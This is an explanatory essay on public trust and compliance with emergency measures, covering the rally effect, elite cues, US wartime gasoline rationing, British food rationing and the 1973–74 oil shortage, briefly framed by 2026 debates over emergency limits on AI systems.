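# Public trust and compliance with emergency measures against unseen or disputed threats

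## What consent to an emergency measure is and how it is measured

An emergency measure is a restriction or duty that a government imposes quickly, and describes as temporary, to meet an urgent danger. Examples include petrol rationing, curfews, lockdowns, compulsory vaccination and an order to switch off a computer service. Nearly all of them depend on large numbers of people cooperating when no police officer is watching. Often those people never encounter the danger themselves and know about the virus or the oil shortfall only from a minister, a newspaper or a neighbour. Researchers have studied whether a restriction can keep public support under these conditions, and for how long, mostly in wars and epidemics. In 2026 the same question arose about artificial intelligence (AI), as Americans argued over emergency limits on the most capable systems.

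"Support" for a measure can mean consent or compliance, and either can easily occur without the other. Consent is people's acceptance that a measure is justified, and it shows in surveys, elections and the absence of organised resistance. Compliance is doing what the measure requires, whether from agreement, habit or fear of a penalty.

Many people in France complied without consenting. In December 2020, as COVID-19 vaccination was starting, fewer than half of French poll respondents intended to have the vaccine, but more than 90% of adults eventually did. *The Influence of Social Media and Institutional Trust on Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that large parts of the population still doubted that it was safe or that it worked. One reason for the high uptake was the health pass, a certificate that people had to show to enter restaurants and cinemas or board long-distance trains. *COVID-19 Vaccination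 Rate under Different Political Incentive* estimates that the pass led many young people to get vaccinated, but not most of the vulnerable people who were still unvaccinated. In *Exploration of attitudes regarding uptake of COVID-19 vaccines among vaccine hesitant adults*, some British adults likewise gave a pass as the only reason they had been, or would be, vaccinated. Almost all participants saw passes as coercion, and one who expected to give in so that they could travel thought less of the government for it.

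People can also consent to a rule and still break it. A driver can vote for a lower speed limit outside the school, sincerely believe in it, and break it when she is late for work.

People can also consent to a measure while being critical of it. *Population perception of mandatory childhood vaccination programme before its implementation, France, 2017* reports a survey conducted before France extended compulsory childhood vaccination. In the sample, 81.7% favoured vaccination, 64.5% favoured mandatory vaccination, and 56.9% considered the mandate authoritarian. If the last two percentages both describe the whole sample, at least 21% of respondents favoured the mandate even though they considered it authoritarian.

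### The rally effect

Approval of leaders sometimes jumps at the start of a crisis. *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (Mueller, 1970) is the classic statement of this effect. John Mueller analyzed about 300 Gallup poll results, from 1945 to January 1969, on whether Americans approved of the way the president was handling his job. He used multiple regression to estimate how much time in office, major international events, economic slump and war each contributed to approval. He counted an international event as a rally point if it involved the United States and the president directly and was "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused", as quoted in *The "Rally-'Round-the-Flag" Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray, 2017). In Mueller's account, such events briefly interrupt a president's general decline in popularity, while a war that drags on deepens it.

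Mueller's 1973 book included the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in its list of rally events, alongside summits and victories. Hetherington and Nelson (2003), in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*, quote his finding that the public reacted to good and bad news in much the same way.

Later studies questioned how large these rallies were. Mueller had also counted the start of each presidential term as a rally point. When Kernell (1978), in *Explaining Presidential Popularity*, left out the inaugurations, the correlation between rallies and popularity turned negative for Truman, Eisenhower and Johnson. Critics also objected that the early studies had picked famous crises. Researchers who used independently compiled lists found very small rallies on average. Murray collects the figures: no change across major deployments of American forces from 1950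 to 1984, 1.4 points across 41 crises between 1950 and 1985, and about 3.5 points for military disputes that arose during a crisis but outside an ongoing war. Only full-scale wars, 2% of the cases in one of these lists, reliably produced large rallies. The record looks worse for leaders outside the United States. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, examined 46 military disputes in 27 countries and found that they lowered approval on average.

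A government that expects a crisis to increase its public support is therefore counting on an exception. But the exceptions can be very large, as after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they need explaining.

### Patriotism or a silent opposition

Some researchers explain the rally by patriotism. They argue that under an outside threat people think of themselves first as members of the nation, and that the president is its most visible symbol. A variant of this idea is that frightened people turn to whoever seems able to protect them. The research after 2001 that Murray reviews puts more emphasis on citizens' anger and their wish for the commander-in-chief to respond to an attacker. People can feel fear without an attacker to be angry with, which may partly explain why several leaders also gained approval in the first months of COVID-19.

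The political scientist Richard Brody thought patriotism did not adequately explain why the public rallies behind a president in a crisis. President Ford got a rally when Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, but President Johnson got none when North Korea seized the *Pueblo* in 1968. If rallying were a reflex, Brody argued, both presidents should have gained. He attributed rallies to news coverage instead. In a sudden crisis the president has nearly all the information, so opposition leaders keep quiet or offer mild support. Reporters, who normally build their stories from disputes among politicians, then have little criticism to report, and the public concludes that the president is doing well. Baker and Oneal (2001), in *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?*, gave this view its broadest test, using all 193 military disputes involving the United States from 1933 to 1992. Rallies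 were more likely when the White House made statements about the dispute and when both parties backed its policy.

Hetherington and Nelson reasonably reply that Ford sent in the Marines while Johnson left the *Pueblo* in captivity, so the two events did not give patriots the same reason to cheer. They also suspect that Brody has reversed cause and effect, since politicians may withhold criticism because the public has already rallied. When the Republican candidate John Connally criticised President Carter a day after Iranians took American hostages in 1979, the public reacted with such hostility that he reversed himself. Democratic leaders who criticised the invasion of Grenada in 1983 backed down in the same way.

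The explanations make different predictions. If patriotism drives a rally, it should last while people feel that the whole nation is in danger, and fade as they go back to thinking of themselves as Democrats or Republicans. No rally should follow a danger that looks small or like someone else's problem. If the opposition's silence drives it, the rally should end when prominent critics speak up and reporters cover them, even if the danger is as great as before, and it should never begin if critics object on the first day. Hetherington and Nelson use patriotism to explain why rallies start and the opposition's behaviour to explain how long they last. That seems a fair reading of the American cases, but results matter as well. Carter's approval rose after the hostage seizure and then fell steeply as his efforts to free the hostages failed. Another fairly robust pattern is that a new crisis rarely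 brings a rally when the country is already at war.

The American war with Iran in 2026 produced no rally. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reports that President Trump's approval was 41% just before the attack of 28 February and 39% on 7 April. The patriotism explanation can account for this, because 59% of respondents in an early poll said that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat. Brody's theory can too, because Democrats were demanding a vote in Congress, although Ramsay and Gallagher note that the party's leaders took few other positions on the war. The case does not settle the argument between the two, but it does show how fast people can make up their minds. Majority opinion formed almost at once, and the administration's later explanations never raised support.

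### Elite cues, and dangers that people cannot check

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, expert or commentator that people use to judge what they cannot check themselves. People do not need one to know that their kitchen is flooded, but they have almost nothing else to go on when they hear that a foreign dictator is working with terrorists. Before the Iraq war of 2003, the administration of George W. Bush linked Saddam Hussein to the terrorist group al Qaeda, a claim that ordinary citizens could not test. Gershkoff and Kushner suggest that public belief in this link was the main reason three-quarters of Americans supported the war.

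Some cues influence people more than others. *Crossing the Water's Edge* (Baum and Groeling, 2008) argues that what politicians say to each other may matter less than which parts of it the news reports, and that more credible messages are more persuasive. An opposition senator who backs the president's emergency order gives listeners more reason to believe the emergency is real than the president's spokesman does, because she has less to gain from backing it.

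A threat is unseen if most people know of it from reports rather than their own experience, and disputed if people with a following publicly contest its existence or size. It can have either property without the other. Lead in tap water is unseen but hardly disputed once the laboratory results are in. Everybody feels a heatwave, but commentators can still argue over whether it justifies closing schools. A flooded high street is neither unseen nor disputed, while the supposed alliance between Saddam Hussein and al Qaeda was both.

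People may also dispute only part of the claim. An emergency measure requires a threat that is urgent as well as dangerous. In the first days of the Iran war, 61% of Americans agreed that Iran was a real national security threat, but when another pollster asked a few days later, most rejected the claim that the threat had been imminent.

When people cannot see a threat, they depend on cues, and when the threat is also disputed, those cues conflict. People then have to decide whom to believe, and party loyalty is an easy way to decide. This is how a partisan gap, a difference in belief or behaviour between supporters of rival parties, can develop even over a threat that is not political in itself, such as a germ.

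### What the measurements can and cannot show

Approval polls are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to misread. For a start, most of them ask about a leader. A person can approve of a president and resent his curfew. Wording also moves the answers. In the first days of the Iran war Fox News found 50% approval of "the current U.S. military action", while CNN found 41% approval of the decision to take such action. When Pew asked how the war was going and offered "somewhat well" as the middle of five answers, 54% chose that or something better. YouGov made the middle answer neutral, and 28% chose something better than it. (Pollsters also differ in their methods, so wording may not explain the whole of either gap.)

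Estimates of even a famous rally in presidential approval depend on when and how researchers measure it. Hetherington and Nelson put George H. W. Bush's gain in the 1991 Gulf War at 18 points, measured at the launch of the American attack. Ramsay and Gallagher put it at about 30, measured after the victory. Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, gives 29, but in net approval (approval minus disapproval), which counts each person who switches sides twice.

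Trust scales measure something broader, typically how often people trust the government to do what is right. The answers depend on what respondents have in mind. When ABC News asked the question in January 2002, 38% gave trusting answers after an introduction that mentioned the economy, health care and education, compared with 69% after one that mentioned national security and the war on terrorism. Hetherington and Nelson infer that trust surges in a crisis because people are judging the government on the crisis, and falls when they return to their usual criteria. A high trust score in an emergency is therefore poor evidence that people would trust the same government with a different restriction.

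The simplest way to measure compliance is to ask people what they did. They tend to overstate it, because few like to tell a stranger that they broke a rule meant to protect others. A list experiment reduces some of this bias by letting people report a violation without admitting it directly. Researchers split a sample at random and show one half four harmless statements, asking only how many are true. The other half sees the same four plus "I broke the curfew last week". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% broke the curfew. The method needs large samples, however, and cannot identify who broke the rule.

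Phone-location data don't rely on people to admit breaking a rule, but they record only where devices went, not why. A nurse on her way to a night shift and a man on his way to a party leave the same kind of trace, and the data miss people who have no smartphone or who leave it at home. Sales records cover only legal shops, so they miss the black market, and a fall in petrol sales may mean that people cut back or that the pumps were empty. Accident records are ambiguous too, because a drop in road deaths after the government lowers the speed limit may mean that drivers slowed down or that they drove less.

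Nearly all these measures reach the public as averages, which can mislead even when every reading behind them is accurate. Suppose that 100 people live under a curfew and that in the first month each of them stays in on 90% of nights. By the fourth month 80 of them still do, but the other 20 have decided that the danger is exaggerated and stay in on 40% of nights. Average compliance is now (80 × 90 + 20 × 40) / 100, or 80%. A newspaper would report a ten-point fall and might well attribute it to fatigue, meaning a decline caused by weariness rather than by a change in the danger or the rules. But if the 20 comply less because a politician they trust called the curfew needless, relaxing the rules to give everyone a rest would not address the cause. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to follow the same people from month to month, because a poll that draws a fresh sample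 each time cannot track how individuals change.

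## Wartime rationing in the United States and Britain

In December 1942 the American government rationed gasoline across the country to save tyres. Most regions had plenty of gasoline, and motorists there knew it. They could not see the national stock of rubber, and a large minority did not believe it was low.

Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, estimates that Japan's conquests in South-East Asia early in 1942 deprived the United States of 97% of its natural rubber. The American stockpile peaked that April at about 634,000 long tons (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), and the country had used about 781,000 in 1941 alone. Synthetic rubber eventually arrived in quantity, but manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber in almost every product. By the end of 1944 the natural stock was down to about 94,000 tons, and Field concludes that it would have run out if the war had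 continued into 1946. Americans who doubted the need to ration fuel to save rubber were therefore wrong about the danger, although they were right that their own part of the country had fuel to spare.

### Eastern rationing and the X cards

The eastern states had a separate shortage that was much easier to see. German submarines began sinking coastal tankers in January 1942, and by May they had cut daily gasoline deliveries to the East Coast by 80%, according to *Sorry No Gas*, a late-1970s article in American Heritage. On 15 May the Office of Price Administration (OPA), which ran rationing and price control, began rationing gasoline in seventeen eastern states. The basic "A" card allowed about three gallons a week. Motorists who said they needed their cars for work could request a "B" card, and supposedly essential users could get an "X" card, which allowed unlimited gasoline.

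Americans had rallied behind their government after Pearl Harbor, but when gasoline rationing began five months later, many cheated at once. Time's *First Blow* reported that fewer than a quarter of motorists in the seventeen rationed states had accepted the basic card in the opening days. Thousands had lied to their rationing boards. One man applied for a B card, which allowed more gasoline, claiming to be allergic to trolley cars, and some owners registered their station wagons as ambulances.

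Two hundred members of Congress applied for and received X cards, and newspapers across the country mocked them. When Senator Sheridan Downey of California proposed that Congress give up any special privileges, the Senate voted it down 62 to 2. Senator Alben Barkley complained that if voters could not trust their current representatives to buy only the gasoline they needed, they should send honest men to Washington, but other motorists could have made the same argument about their own honesty.

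The OPA then ordered boards to publish the names of X and B card holders, promised to investigate the holders, and reminded them that a false statement could bring a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison. Drivers in Nassau County, New York, handed back 500 X cards, though their compliance did not necessarily mean they agreed with the rules. Time's reporter nevertheless thought that grumbling and cheating were far from organised opposition, and none appeared in the East.

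### Mixed signals in the summer of 1942

Some officials said early on that the national rubber problem would require a national rule. In May, the Wanganui Chronicle's *U.S. Petrol Rationing* (1942) reported that the government's rubber coordinator, A. B. Newhall, had called nationwide gasoline rationing inevitable by the end of the summer. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House and a Texan, saw no reason for it, according to a Seton Hall University blog on the period. Because political leaders disagreed, motorists could follow whichever view they preferred.

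President Roosevelt did not settle the matter. At a press conference he called himself the greatest expert on rubber in the United States and said that even he did not know who was right. He added that he could understand why a man with a good car, four good tyres and an oil well next door might want to go on driving. American Heritage attributes his caution to the November congressional elections. In a June broadcast (*President Franklin D. Roosevelt's Broadcast to the Nation on Rubber*), Roosevelt asked people to hand in old raincoats, garden hoses and bathing caps, to drive less and to keep their speed down. They handed in about 400,000 tons of scrap. But reclaimed rubber is inferior to new rubber, and the country already had more scrap than its reclaiming plants could process in many months.

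Congress lost patience and passed a bill to create a separate rubber agency. Roosevelt vetoed it on 6 August and, in his *Letter to Bernard M. Baruch Requesting a Survey of the Rubber Situation* of the same day, called for a small committee of "distinguished and disinterested citizens". Its members were Bernard Baruch, a financier who had directed industrial mobilisation in the First World War; James Conant, the president of Harvard; and Karl Compton, a physicist and president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

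American Heritage treats the committee as a clever way for Roosevelt to avoid a decision. It was also a way to find a messenger people would believe. An article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, predicted that the public would accept the three men's findings as technically correct and non-political. It added that gasoline rationing could save tyres only if people believed the rubber shortage was real.

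### The Baruch report

*Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942), delivered on 10 September, began with a calculation that any reader could check. The United States had 578,000 tons of crude rubber in July 1942 and could expect to import 53,000 more by January 1944, for a total of 631,000. Military and other essential needs over that period came to 842,000 tons, excluding tyres for private cars. Synthetic rubber had to supply the missing 211,000 tons, and most of it would have to come from plants that were not yet running.

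War workers needed private cars because many of the new arms factories were far from any bus or tram. In the Los Angeles area, about seven in ten war workers drove to their jobs. Tyres on civilian cars were wearing out eight times faster than owners could replace them. The committee proposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which it expected to make tyres last nearly 40% longer. It also proposed compulsory tyre inspections and a cut in average driving from 6,700 to 5,000 miles a year.

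Gasoline coupons were used to enforce that last target because inspectors could not track how far each of 27 million cars went, but no car could go far without fuel. The report said openly that the limit on gasoline was "wholly a measure of rubber saving". It also argued that a rule covering only some regions would be unfair and would not work.

The committee had considered giving motorists more tyres and trusting them to be careful, but rejected the idea. Americans had already reduced their average mileage from about 9,000 before the war, and the committee believed they had done so largely because they feared they could not replace their tyres. It expected people to go back to driving nearly as much as before if the government removed that fear without imposing a limit. The committee also wanted to protect those willing to save rubber from being exploited by the few who were not.

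The report was probably more believable because it blamed the government for the crisis, listing procrastination, indecision and clashes of personality among the causes, so readers could hardly dismiss it as the administration's excuse. It probably also helped that the report said the government could ease the restrictions before the end of 1943 if the synthetic plants met reasonable expectations. The report expressed confidence that Americans would "gladly accept" the measures once they knew the facts.

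In late September 1942, the US government announced that a speed limit would begin on 1 October and nationwide gasoline rationing on about 22 November (Office of War Information, *Victory*, 1942). Time's *They Don't Understand* reported that a bloc of 75 western congressmen demanded a 90-day delay. They did not get it, but rationing was postponed to 1 December, which Roosevelt (1942) attributed to printing and transportation problems in his *Letter to the Rubber Director and the Price Administrator*. American Heritage infers that the public accepted the decision from the low turnout in the November elections and from Republican gains that were normal for a midterm. This is weak evidence, since people voted before nationwide rationing had begun.

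The Office of War Information's *Special Bulletin* (1942) briefed volunteer speakers on ten objections to gasoline rationing that they could expect to hear. Some people said that the country had enough rubber, or that the speed limit alone would save the tyres. Others suspected that easterners had devised the plan, and speakers were to reply that seven of its ten designers came from the West. People in Indiana said that they had already cut their driving voluntarily. The suggested reply was that gasoline sales had fallen by 43% in the rationed East between September 1941 and September 1942, but by only 18% elsewhere. That comparison exaggerates the effect of coupons, because the East also had far less gasoline to sell.

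The last objection was that Congress had asked for a postponement, which the bulletin flatly denied. Congress as a body had made no such request, but a listener who had read about the 75 congressmen would have had some reason to distrust the speaker.

### What motorists believed in December

In March 1943, the Office of War Information published *U. S. Government Transportation Campaigns*, a plan for its next publicity drive. The plan included poll results from December 1942 that compared the eastern states, where drivers had lived with gasoline rationing since May, with areas where it had just begun.

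| Share of respondents who believed that | Areas rationed earlier | Newly rationed areas |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide gasoline rationing was necessary | 79% | 67% |
| There was a serious shortage of rubber | 74% | 67% |
| Gasoline rationing was the best way to save rubber | 84% | 82% |

In some oil-producing areas of Texas, Oklahoma and California, only 40% of people polled thought nationwide gasoline rationing was necessary. People there could see the most gasoline and had the most to lose if less of it was sold, but the poll does not show which mattered more.

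In the newly rationed areas, 82% agreed that gasoline rationing was the best way to save rubber, but only 67% believed that rubber was seriously short (last row of the table). If the same people answered both questions, at least 15% agreed with the remedy but did not believe the shortage was serious. These people needed a reason to believe in the shortage, and another explanation of how gasoline coupons saved tyres would not have persuaded them.

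Support for rationing was 12 points higher in the East, where people had already lived with it for months. Experience may have reassured them, but they had also seen "Out of Gas" signs at their filling stations. Slightly more easterners called rationing necessary than believed there was a rubber shortage, which suggests that some had the gasoline shortage in mind.

No known survey isolates the effect of the Baruch report. The publicity plan describes awareness of the rubber problem as growing, but it gives no figure from before September to compare with the December results. By December people had also heard three months of official publicity and seen their neighbours queue for coupons. The poll does show that about a third of people in the newly rationed areas were still unconvinced that there was a serious shortage. The shortage was real, the country was at war, and the president had backed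 a unanimous report by three eminent men, which was repeated on the radio for months.

The government's publicists wrote that the shortage had been "shouted so loud and long" that more repetition had little effect. This is an early description of alert fatigue, in which people respond less to each warning as warnings accumulate. The publicists planned to talk less about victory and more about the motorist's own car. They reasoned that drivers would slow down more readily to keep riding than to win the war, because drivers did not believe that America would lose it. In new slogans, they would promise people that they would keep their jobs, homes and radios. Under the plan, publicists were also never to hint that the armed forces were to blame for the shortage.

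### Coupons, points and neighbours

Under the national system, every car owner could have an A ration, at first four gallons of gasoline a week, enough for about sixty miles. Commuters with a longer drive could apply for a B ration. The C ration went to people whose driving served the war or the public welfare, such as doctors and many war workers. About half of all owners got a B or a C. Each car had a windshield sticker showing its ration letter, so anyone could see what the driver had claimed.

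At the pump, the attendant tore out coupons that carried the car's licence number and expired after a set period. The station owner passed them to his wholesaler, who delivered only as much gasoline as the coupons covered. The wholesaler passed them to the supplier, and they ended up at a collection point, usually a bank, where clerks counted and destroyed them. A station owner who sold gasoline without coupons would therefore run short unless he could find coupons elsewhere.

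Many foods were rationed by points. A tin of peaches required points as well as money, and each person received a fixed number of points per period. When peaches became scarce, officials raised the number of points required, and shoppers bought something else. This let families choose what to eat while preventing rich families from buying all the peaches. *Rationing, Why and How*, a pamphlet from the Office of Price Administration, described rationing as "universal sharing" and a way to distribute the burdens of war fairly.

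Gasoline rationing followed a different idea of fairness, with larger rations for people who needed to drive more, such as a nurse who lived twenty miles from the hospital. The Office of Price Administration had about 5,600 local boards judge these claims, staffed mostly by unpaid volunteers from both parties. Motorists found it hard to lie about their commutes to board members who lived on their street. One woman in Dunkirk, New York, wrote to ask her board not to give her husband a B sticker for extra gasoline, because he wanted it only to go out with other women. But board members could also do favours for friends they knew locally. American Heritage concludes that most of the higher rations were legitimate and calls the system about as fair as anyone could have devised.

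Federal officials had to rule on hard cases in gasoline rationing. Country lawyers could get C rations, but city lawyers could not. People could get a B sticker for volunteer work at their church, but not a C sticker for attending services. A victory garden qualified its owner for extra gasoline only if it was larger than 1,500 square feet. Each ruling can be defended, but each also gave some people a grievance against a rule they might have accepted in general.

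### How far Americans complied

American Heritage calls the results startlingly effective. Civilian gasoline consumption fell from 18.0 billion gallons in 1941 to 14.4 billion in 1942, and by another 20% in 1943. The average car went 9,663 miles in 1941 and 6,366 in 1943. There were over 16,000 fewer traffic deaths in 1943 than in the last year of peace, although this was because people drove less as well as more slowly.

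Most of the fall in driving seems to have come before gasoline rationing became national. Conant and colleagues estimated that average mileage was already down by about 26% in September 1942, when most of the country had no gasoline rationing. The total fall by 1943 was about 34%. The two estimates start from slightly different pre-war figures, and the first includes eastern drivers who were already using coupons. Motorists could not buy new tyres, so they drove less to make the old ones last. Even with national rationing, average mileage did not fall to the committee's target of 5,000 miles in 1943.

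A black market grew up around gasoline coupons. Thieves stole coupons worth 300 million gallons from local boards in 650 robberies during the first eighteen months, and late in 1944 the OPA was finding counterfeits worth 1.5 million gallons a week. Most of these coupons went to filling stations, whose owners used them to account for gasoline they had sold to favoured customers at higher prices. The sociologist Marshall Clinard, who studied the wartime black market as a form of white-collar crime, concluded that between a fifth and a half of station operators had broken the rules at some time. American Heritage also gives an estimate that the black market took about 5% of the civilian gasoline supply at its peak, which is compatible with Clinard's figure if many dealers cheated a little.

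Some contemporary numbers are much less believable. *Newsweek* quoted Chester Bowles, head of the OPA from 1943, as estimating that trade in illegal coupons came to a billion dollars a month. If the black market handled 5% of a daily supply of about 50 million gallons, that would be roughly $13 a gallon.

Bowles estimated that 2% to 5% of people were dishonest by nature, about 20% obeyed without question, and the remaining 75% or so wanted to be honest but did not want to be suckers. He offered no survey to support these figures, but they fit the Baruch committee's worry that careless drivers would take advantage of careful ones. They also explain why a rumour of cheating could do as much harm as cheating. Once people heard about a flourishing black market, they suspected there was plenty of gasoline after all.

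Time reported that the psychologist Floyd Allport had tested twelve false rumours about rationing on 537 residents of Syracuse, New York. The most popular, which 45% believed, was that a prominent official had three cars and a large underground tank of gasoline for his own use. Residents had some reason to find this plausible after the X card affair. (Time also wrote that one person in four believed at least one of the rumours, which cannot be right if 45% believed this one.)

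The government's worst mistake was to ban pleasure driving. In January 1943 the OPA forbade it throughout the East, even for drivers who had saved their coupons. Inspectors stopped people on the way to concerts and weddings and could take away their rations. A family could make one trip to close up a summer house, provided they came straight back and did not use the trip for pleasure. The New York Automobile Club accused the inspectors of using "Gestapo methods". In March the Office of War Information was still telling its publicists that the ban had shown how much people could cut their driving without undue hardship. Bowles, who was then running rationing in Connecticut, later called the ban an unenforceable fiasco. The OPA lifted it in September, and American Heritage judges that it had probably saved very little gasoline.

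Coupons limited how much people drove but let them choose the purpose of their trips. Under the ban, inspectors judged whether a trip was worth taking and punished people who had stayed within their ration. This may be why motorists who tolerated the coupons resented the ban so much more.

### Price control after the war

Gasoline rationing ended on the evening of 15 August 1945, the day Americans celebrated victory over Japan. Bowles went on the radio and told motorists to paste their remaining coupons in their memory books. Most food rationing ended that autumn. But the OPA kept its maximum prices for most consumer goods in force, because a rush to spend wartime savings might cause inflation.

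The law authorizing price ceilings expired on 30 June 1946, after President Truman vetoed an extension he considered too weak. Prices rose quickly. Congress passed a new law in late July, and ceilings on meat returned around the start of September. Farmers had rushed animals to market over the summer while prices were uncontrolled, and many now held back the rest, hoping the ceilings would be lifted. Butchers ran out of meat. Truman ended price controls on meat in mid-October, and three weeks later the Republicans won both houses of Congress.

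Voters had other complaints in 1946, including a wave of strikes, so the election does not measure opposition to price control alone. But the apparent reason for shortages had also changed. In 1943 a shopper who found no steak could tell herself that a soldier was eating it. In October 1946 she saw an empty counter and read in her newspaper that farmers had cattle they would not sell at the legal price.

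### Fair shares in Britain

Britain began rationing food in January 1940 and depended on rationing more heavily than the United States did, because it imported much of what it ate. Each household registered with particular shops, and each person was entitled to the same weekly amount of basic foods such as bacon, butter and sugar. A flat-rate ration works only if the government can guarantee the full amount to everyone. For foods in smaller or less regular supply, such as tinned fish, the government introduced points rationing at the end of 1941. Bread and potatoes were not rationed during the war, so that people who were still hungry could fill up on them.

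British ministers and officials appealed to the principle of "fair shares", under which everyone had the same right to butter, whatever their class. In June 1942 interviewers from the government's Wartime Social Survey asked 2,047 people, "What do you think about Food Rationing?" and wrote down their answers. The survey's report, *Food Rationing*, states that 53.8% approved of the idea. Another 26.7% made no criticism and said only that they had enough or could just manage, while 14.4% were dissatisfied.

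The question offered no list of answers, so the 53.8% includes only people who volunteered approval. A yes-or-no question would probably have produced a higher figure. Without being prompted, about 12% said that rationing was a fair way of distributing food and 4.2% said that it was unfair and left them short, but most people did not mention fairness.

Satisfaction varied widely by occupation. Among professional and managerial workers, 67.9% approved and 7.3% were dissatisfied, while in shipyards and heavy factories 36.7% approved and 30.0% were dissatisfied. A riveter used far more energy in a day than a bank manager, so an equal ration left him hungrier. Most of the dissatisfied heavy workers complained that they did not get enough, and fewer than a third of them called the system unfair. In two very small groups, 27 of the 61 building and road workers were dissatisfied, compared with only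 6 of the 57 farm workers, who may have had easier access to food outside the ration.

Approval also differed by region. It was 74.1% in southern England and East Anglia but only 33.3% in Scotland. Scots were not much more dissatisfied than average, however, because 42.5% of them said only that they were satisfied with their rations or could manage. Many people went along with rationing without enthusiasm, and a poll that counted only enthusiastic answers would miss them.

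A second survey from 1942 asked about rationing household fuel, which the government was considering. According to MOI Digital, an online archive of Ministry of Information papers, 53.5% approved and 35.3% disapproved. Among miners, 60% disapproved. As in the oil districts of Texas and California, people who worked near the supply were especially reluctant to ration it. Miners also had a personal interest, because many received cheap or free coal with their wages. The government dropped the plan after Conservative members of Parliament objected.

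### Austerity without a war

British rationing continued for nine years after the war ended, and some of it became stricter. In July 1946 the Labour government rationed bread, which had not been rationed during the war. The reasons were a world shortage of grain, Britain's lack of dollars to buy it, and the need to feed people in the British-occupied part of Germany. These problems were real, but most shoppers knew of them only from ministers and newspapers, whereas in 1941 shoppers had been able to hear the bombers themselves.

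Organised resistance, rare in wartime, now appeared. Irene Lovelock, a vicar's wife, had founded the British Housewives' League in 1945 out of anger at food queues, and it campaigned loudly against bread rationing. Critics dismissed the League as a front for the Conservatives. The Conservatives attacked controls as a product of socialism, while Labour defended them as a way to ensure fair shares. Controls, on which the parties had broadly cooperated during the war, became an electoral issue. Bread rationing ended in July 1948, but meat, sugar and fats remained rationed.

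Labour's majority in Parliament fell to five seats in the election of February 1950. In October 1951 the Conservatives won after promising to set the people free from controls. Labour, which had defended rationing for six years, still received more votes than the Conservatives, 48.8% to 48.0%, and lost because of how its votes were spread across constituencies. The result is therefore weak evidence that the public had rejected rationing. The new government took almost three years to end it. Sweets came off the ration in February 1953, sugar that September, and meat in July 1954.

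### Fairness and the other explanations

Wartime consent is often explained by people's willingness to accept almost any sacrifice if everybody shares it. The American quarrels partly support this. Motorists were angriest about the congressmen's X cards and about a pleasure-driving ban that penalised people who had kept to their ration. The war was going on as before in both cases, so it cannot explain why these measures annoyed people more than the ordinary coupons did.

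Rationing could be fair without giving everyone equal amounts. British shoppers got the same amount of butter, while American drivers got different amounts of gasoline. In both countries, people could check how the rules applied to others because they knew what their neighbours were entitled to, and in America a car's windscreen showed its gasoline entitlement.

But fairness cannot explain why support declined after the war, because Britain shared out food on much the same principle in 1947 as in 1942. Full employment does not explain the decline either, since Britain still had nearly full employment in the late 1940s. High wages did make rationing easier to bear during the war, when American Heritage describes citizens stuck on their front porches with full wallets.

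Enforcement was better at making people comply than at winning their consent. Threats of prison got people to return their X cards, and closer tracking of coupons reduced the black market by the winter of 1944–45. But inspectors pushed hardest over pleasure driving, and this turned people against the system.

The end of a visible war fits the timing best. Signs of the effect appeared even before the war ended. In December 1942, after the Allied victories in North Africa, the Office of War Information warned its speakers that rising optimism was making people less willing to follow the rules. Peace removed the danger that had justified the whole system, so governments had to defend controls by pointing to inflation, grain supplies and dollar reserves.

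Britain's experience still does not prove that the enemy's defeat was decisive, because rationing became harsher at the same time. Some rations fell below their wartime level, and bread rationing restricted the food that people had used to fill the gaps. Weariness after seven or eight years of queuing would also have made people less willing to accept rationing. American gasoline rationing might have provided a cleaner test if it had continued into peacetime and nothing else had changed. Bowles ended it within hours of the victory, so nobody knows how long motorists would have put up with it.

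## The American energy shortage of 1973–74

Americans ran short of gasoline again in the winter of 1973–74, this time in peacetime. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. When the United States flew weapons to Israel, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to America until the following March. The world price of crude oil roughly quadrupled. President Nixon warned in November that the winter's petroleum supply would fall at least 10% short of demand, and perhaps 17%.

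President Nixon asked Americans to turn down their heating and drive less, and Congress passed year-round daylight saving time and a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Nixon did not bring back gasoline rationing by coupon, which the government had introduced in 1942.

### Why people blamed Washington and the oil companies

Motorists queuing at filling stations could not see how much oil the companies held in storage or at sea. Officials did not know much more. In *Energy Crisis*, a broadcast from the period in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, a speaker at a hearing admits, "The facts are we do not have the facts."

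People had several reasons to be suspicious. In January 1974 the major oil companies reported high profits, and a company that earns more when its product is scarce has a motive to make it scarce (some people now suspect AI companies of exaggerating danger for their own gain). Gasoline had also started to run short before the embargo, so the Arab embargo could not fully explain the shortage. Federal price controls probably lengthened the queues. Nixon was poorly placed to win the public's trust because he was fighting the Watergate investigation.

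The best figures come from the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago, which interviewed a fresh national sample every week. The researchers published early results in *Science* in April 1974 and the full set that December in *The Impact of the 1973-1974 Oil Embargo on the American Household* (Murray, Minor and colleagues, 1974). They found that government warnings about unheated homes had largely failed to come true, since fewer than 3% of homeowners with oil heating reported trouble with their latest purchase. But by February, 56% of car-owning households had had trouble getting gasoline in the past month, ranging from 20% in the Rocky Mountains to 83% on the Pacific coast.

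In January and February, interviewers asked roughly 1,250 people which group was most responsible for the shortage. On average, 40% chose the government in Washington. Oil and gas companies usually came second and led only in late January, just after the news about their profits. Each week's sample was under 200 people, so chance may explain part of that change. Few people blamed the Arabs.

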